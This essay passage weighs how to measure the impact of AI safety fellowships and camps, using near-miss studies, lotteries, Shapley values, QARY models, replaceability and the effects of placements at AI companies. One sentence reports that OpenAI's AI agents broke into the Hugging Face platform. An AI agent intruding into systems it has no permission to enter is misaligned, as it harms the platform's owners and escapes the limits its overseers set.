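Someone who had selected participants for ML4Good raised a related objection, that a near-miss study leaves out the strongest participants. They said a bootcamp of 15 people is run mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another commenter suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half the impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help, so the program may make the most difference for marginal applicants. This is plausible but untested, and the effect would have to be large to answer the objection.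 If the bootcamp's top three have as much impact as the other 12 together, each has on average four times the impact of one of the others. Even if the program converted the top three at half the rate of the others, they would account for a third of its counterfactual impact. And Hobbhahn, who must have been a strong applicant, says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

At MATS, mentors choose their own fellows, and staff only help. Kidd describes the mentors, who are volunteers, as the program's main client. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past rounds wouldn't require any mentor to take someone they hadn't chosen. But because each mentor chooses separately, MATS may have no single cutoff to study. A study could instead compare the last person each mentor chose with the first person that mentor turned down, and pool the pairs, much as Bol and colleagues pooled applicants by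 their rank in each competition. The eighth cohort had 57 mentors, so it would supply up to 57 pairs if the mentors had kept ranked lists.

Kidd's other objection is time. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and says that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations, take six to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters rightly argues that this "wartime" thinking favors a backward-looking study, which doesn't disrupt a current cohort and can use older cohorts whose results have had time to appear. Such a study could even test acceleration, MATS's main aim, by comparing how long people on each side of the cutoff took to get their first job in the field.

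A program could run a backward-looking study privately and publish it only if it liked the result. Publicly registering the outcome measure and method in advance would make this harder, but the program could still have run the analysis privately before registering.

### A lottery among applicants

Another commenter, who judged the programs by the standards of global health, suggested that MATS randomize one round among its best applicants. Chance alone would then decide which of them were admitted, and the comparison would cover strong applicants as well as borderline ones. It could also show how the program helps, such as whether it leads to more jobs but not better ones.

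Kidd thought the benefits would be modest, and that MATS might end up with slightly worse fellows and waste the time of its top mentors, who wouldn't accept people they hadn't picked. The commenter who proposed the lottery conceded that it would be hard on the best applicants. A third person in the discussion thought the lottery could be fair if MATS announced it in advance, since the ranking among the top applicants is mostly noise. They suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had been good enough.

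Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find careers in animal advocacy, provides a precedent. It randomly chose 161 of 321 applicants for an online course and 68 of 134 applicants for one-to-one advising calls, and turned the rest down. After six months, the share of people reporting a new role in which they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher among those offered calls than among those turned down for them. However, the people turned down were less likely to answer the follow-up survey, which makes the comparison unreliable. When the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data, it found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

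Animal Advocacy Careers has also said that, for one of its services, it won't assign half the applicants to a control group again. The experiment had kept it from serving as many people as it could. MATS already rejects most of its applicants, so a lottery would change who got the places without reducing their number. MATS could also admit the clear favorites as usual and draw lots only among borderline candidates whom mentors were willing to take. That would address most of Kidd's concerns, though the sample would be small and the result would again apply only near the cutoff.

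### Three programs, one researcher

Even a perfect experiment would leave the problem of shared credit. If someone takes BlueDot's course, joins AI Safety Camp and then attends MATS, and would have dropped out of the field had any one of them been missing, each program can correctly count that person as a researcher it added. Together, the programs would count three additional researchers when there is only one.

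Suppose the course cost $600, the camp $3,000 and MATS $35,000. A donor who funded all three would have paid $38,600 for one researcher, but adding up the programs' claims would give three researchers at about $12,900 each.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends dividing the credit with a method from cooperative game theory. Each program's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the effort, taken over every order in which the programs could have joined. The shares always add up to the total. For example, three programs can join in six orders. If the person needs all three to become a researcher, the program that joins last adds the whole researcher and the other two add nothing. Each program is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

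Ordinary counterfactual credit can also come out too low, as the last row shows.

| What the person needed | Counterfactual credit: BlueDot, camp, MATS | Total | Shapley credit: BlueDot, camp, MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three programs | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| MATS and either of the others | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Any one program | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Filling in the Shapley column requires knowing what would have happened under all eight combinations of the three programs, including none. A near-miss study of MATS gives only the effect of adding MATS to whatever else its applicants had done. The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the person also needed a particular mentor, and the mentor gets credit, each share in the first row falls to a quarter.

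Shapley values are not always the right guide for a donor, either. If BlueDot and MATS are certain to run, $3,000 for the camp buys a whole researcher in the first case, and a donor who credited the camp with only a third would undervalue it. But if several funders each count the whole researcher, they can overspend together. Suppose a researcher is worth $30,000 and each of three necessary programs costs $15,000. Each funder expects to gain $30,000 for $15,000, but together they spend $45,000. EA Forum's *Shapley values* recommends the method as an adjustment for this kind of coordination problem.

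Kidd proposes judging each program by its own stage, which avoids dividing people up. A funder would judge MATS and AI Safety Camp on how well they help people who already understand the problem become able to do research and get funded or hired, and on how much money, time and mentoring this takes. Kidd thinks the earlier step, from knowing nothing about AI safety to understanding it, is generally much cheaper. Funders would compare programs only with others at the same stage.

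This gets rid of the double counting but not the selection bias. A program can look effective at its stage by admitting people who were about to reach the next stage anyway, so the funder would still need to know what happened to similar applicants who didn't get in.

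## Does a job in AI safety count as impact?

Even if a flawless study showed that the invented fellowship had added six researchers for its $600,000, a donor still wouldn't know how much good the money did. Someone else might have done those six jobs equally well, and one outstanding researcher might achieve more than the other five together. The count also leaves out people whom the fellowship only helped to start sooner, and a job that speeds up dangerous AI still counts as a success.

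### Replaceability

A hire adds to the field only if the post would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone worse. None of the programs in the 2026 audit had published anything on this, perhaps because it would mean asking employers instead of participants.

If employers could have filled four of the six posts just as well, the fellowship added only two researchers' worth of work, and its cost per researcher rises from $100,000 to $300,000. That figure may be too high, because one of the four people who missed out may take another post ahead of a weaker candidate, who then looks elsewhere, and so on. The fellowship's contribution is the sum of these small improvements, which is large if posts are standing empty and small if many good candidates are competing for a fixed number of jobs.

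Junior researchers seem to face the second situation. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. That estimate may be low because it missed some organizations, and some fellows attend several programs or go back to a PhD. But to employ even half of the 2026 graduates, the field would have to grow at least four times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025.

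Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. As a result, even organizations with money to spend hire only people who can work independently almost from the start. Julian Hazell described key institutions competing ruthlessly for the few people who can, and he often had fewer candidates to suggest than employers wanted.

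So a researcher who meets that standard may be very hard to replace, while someone slightly below it may not find a job. A program could also relieve the shortage by teaching existing researchers to supervise, without recruiting anyone. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's report, Kidd said that several MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit the program with helping them learn to lead research. Linsefors had heard the same from AI Safety Camp's project leads.

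Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists. It counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, which together trained around 300 people a year. Employers told Kairos that a research opening drew dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research opening might draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who met the core requirements. Żurek likewise found a shortage of senior operations staff who understand the field, and counted only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers in the world. An organization without a good head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it otherwise could.

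If Kairos is right, a funder who counts only researchers is counting the wrong people. Kairos has a stake in the argument because it runs a residency for generalists. The shortage may already be easing, as MATS has since opened a track for founders and field-builders. The evidence on both sides is mostly interviews and impressions. Data on how long vacancies stay open would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published any.

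### If a few people do most of the good

Kairos assumes impact is heavily concentrated in a few people, and pays particular attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants. Grants to projects that began at AI Safety Camp give a rough idea of how uneven results can be. AI Safety Camp puts the total at $1.4 million, of which $594,000 went to one policy project from the eighth camp. Grants show what funders liked, which isn't the same as impact. But if the value of researchers is nearly as uneven, Arb's estimate could be right about the number of career changes and still be a poor measure of what the camp achieved, because one or two of the eight people might account for most of it.

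Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had attempted this in 2023 with models that measure programs in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. The models scale other work up or down from there:

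QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) k(t) d(t) q(t) dt

Here s is a weight for the person's role and a is their ability. The integral runs over 60 years and multiplies hours worked (h), the relevance of the research (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (k), a discount for later work (d), and the chance that the person is still in AI (q). A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it, so the counterfactual is still just as hard to establish.

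The role weights are 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Ten new engineers count as one scientist. If one of the ten becomes a professor instead, the total rises from 1 to 10.9 scientists.

The table shows how much such adjustments change the estimates. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students, and MLSS was a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates. All figures are QARYs per $1 million.

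| Program | Same value for every participant | After weighting for career prospects and roles | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 340 |

The student group and the stipends are nearly tied on a simple headcount. Weighting people by their likely careers puts the stipends more than five times ahead, and the remaining adjustments reduce that lead to about two and a half times.

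These results are no more reliable than the weights, which the Center for AI Safety calls "first-pass guesses". It made most of its assumptions after a moment's thought, then adjusted them to be consistent with one another. It didn't measure whether a professor is worth 100 engineers. QARYs also cover only technical research, so the generalists whom Kairos considers scarcest would count as zero.

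### Converting Arb's estimate into research years

When a commenter pointed Holton to these models, Holton tried to express the camp's results in QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher, the top of Arb's headline range, $1 million produces about 33 researchers. Holton first assumed that each would do the equivalent of ten full years of research, which gives 333 QARYs.

Another commenter objected that this was far too optimistic. The Center for AI Safety discounts research by 20 percent for each year of delay, so even an endless career is worth only five years of work done today. The commenter added that many of the camp's alumni would become engineers, who have a weight of 0.1. Holton accepted the discount, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the rest. Holton added that the true figure would be even lower because newcomers take time to enter the field, for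 example three years.

| Assumption added | Calculation | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full years of research each | 33.3 × 10 | 333 |
| 20 percent yearly discount | 33.3 × 4.5 | 150 |
| Only half become scientists | 150 / 2 | 75 |
| Three-year delay | 75 × 0.8³ | 38 |

The estimate fell by almost 90% without any new information about the camp. Only the $30,000 figure is based on data, which consist of eight career changes and a proposed budget. Holton chose the ten-year career for the comparison and guessed the share of scientists from a list of alumni jobs. The calculation also leaves ability and relevance at 1. The Center for AI Safety considers some topics ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and if all the new researchers worked on one of those, the estimate would rise from 38 to 380.

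The discount rate is a judgment too. The Center for AI Safety argues that new research areas tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence on them. It also considers a rate of 30 percent plausible, which would cut the estimate from 38 to about 19. Others think the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced AI models. With no discount at all, the camp would produce 167 QARYs per $1 million, and the three-year delay would not lower the estimate.

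### Acceleration and other benefits

Kidd justifies MATS's focus on acceleration by arguing that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out along the way, and that most need an apprenticeship with one of a few experienced mentors. On this view, it makes sense to spend the mentors' time on people who are already likely to succeed.

A program that brings 100 people into productive research six months early gains 50 years of work. One that adds five new researchers gains the same amount if they stay for ten years, but only 15 years of work over three years. Anyone who shares Kidd's expectation of artificial general intelligence within a few years should therefore prefer the first program. A 20 percent annual discount also favors the first program, because its gain comes almost immediately and barely shrinks, while the five researchers' ten years are reduced to the equivalent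 of 22 years of work today.

Six months may be an overestimate, however. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10 percent said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. If those groups gained an average of nine months and three and a half months respectively, 100 alumni would have gained about 12 years, slightly less than the five new researchers contribute in three years. Publication dates are a poor guide to careers, but MATS has published no other figures on acceleration. Replaceability applies here too, since someone who gets a job six months early may keep another person out of it.

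AI Safety Camp also helps people enter the field sooner. Ariel Gil, whose organization AI Standards Lab began as a camp project, guessed in the camp's appeal that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without the camp.

New organizations can matter even more because they create jobs instead of filling them. According to Żurek, MATS reports that 10 percent of its pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organizations. The problem of shared credit also applies here. AI Safety Camp lists two founders of Apollo Research among its alumni, while Hobbhahn credits Apollo to MATS.

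Programs also save employers some of the work of finding good candidates. The people MATS interviewed trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. A fellowship gives them months of that evidence. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A program could therefore be useful to employers even if every participant would have entered the field anyway.

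### Jobs at AI companies

Some placements may do harm. AI Safety Camp's organizers list a job at OpenAI among their alumni's positions, but say they consider positions there "net negative" and are seriously concerned about those at other leading AI companies. Holton and Yagudin, by contrast, give a software engineer who moved from Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team as an example of a successful career in AI safety. If one of the invented fellowship's six researchers joined OpenAI, a donor who thought that job did as much harm as each of the others did good would subtract it from the other five and count four researchers. The cost per researcher would then rise from $100,000 to $150,000.

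About 10 percent of MATS alumni reportedly work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), compared with 80 percent in safety. The harm would cancel out the benefit if the average person in capabilities did eight times as much harm as the average person in safety does good. But these percentages only count where alumni work, and the harm attributable to MATS also depends on what would have happened without it. An alumnus who was already heading for a capabilities job did not get there because of MATS, and a company that could easily have hired someone else gained little.

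In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argued that safety work inside them was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of getting the next model out. Bengio was also recruiting, since the letter asked readers to consider places like LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to build safer AI. A month earlier, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) had made a similar case, arguing that competition pushed every company to underinvest in safety.

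There are good reasons to work inside these companies, and Bengio accepted that their staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. MATS heard that some of this work can't be done anywhere else. For instance, a change that makes a commercial model refuse harmful requests must not make it worse at coding or following instructions, and testing this requires access to the company's systems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, a job that hardly exists outside the company.

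How much such people can achieve depends on how the company treats them. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside investigators after its AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Their experience supports both sides of the question, because they did work no outsider could have done, but the company could end it within a day.

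A funder therefore can't tell from a job title alone whether a placement helped. Attendance at a safety program isn't enough either, since Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, reports hearing of people who apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into an AI company. Kairos counted only organizations it considered committed to the mission, and another funder using its own judgment could reach a quite different total from the same list of alumni.

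### Omitted costs and bad incentives

The C in the formula covers what a program spends but leaves out the time that applicants and mentors give. If an application to SPAR takes five hours, the roughly 5,000 people Kairos turned down in a single round spent 25,000 hours applying, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Mentors' time is scarcer. If the 57 mentors in MATS's eighth cohort each gave five hours a week for 12 weeks, the program used 1.7 years of senior researchers' full-time work, although the mentors got some help with their own research in return.

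Salaries are a much larger omission. At Arb's figure of $80,000 a year, five years of a researcher's work cost $400,000, far more than recruitment. If AI Safety Camp produces a researcher for $30,000 and MATS produces one for $70,000, the MATS researcher must be 2.3 times as valuable to justify the higher recruitment cost. With five years of salary included, the totals are $430,000 and $470,000, and the MATS researcher needs to be only 9 percent more valuable.

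This applies when the same donors pay for both recruitment and research. Holton and Yagudin point out that if a government or a company pays the salary, the donor gets the later research for free and the recruitment cost matters more. But when money for salaries is the bottleneck, recruiting more researchers does not produce more research. Kidd thinks the bottleneck is training and mentoring, and that comparing the cost of a new researcher with a year's salary is misleading because the field needs both.

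Judging programs by their placements also encourages them to recruit people who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a program would raise one applicant's chance of entering from 90 to 95 percent and another's from 5 to 25 percent. The second gains four times as much from the program, but an organizer who wants a high placement rate will choose the first. Żurek makes the related point that fellows who arrive less committed to AI safety may be more likely to leave, but a program can make more difference to those who stay.

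Counting only counterfactual researchers would fix that incentive but create another. Organizers would score best by looking for people who had never considered AI safety, even if the same money could have helped an exceptional researcher start a year sooner.
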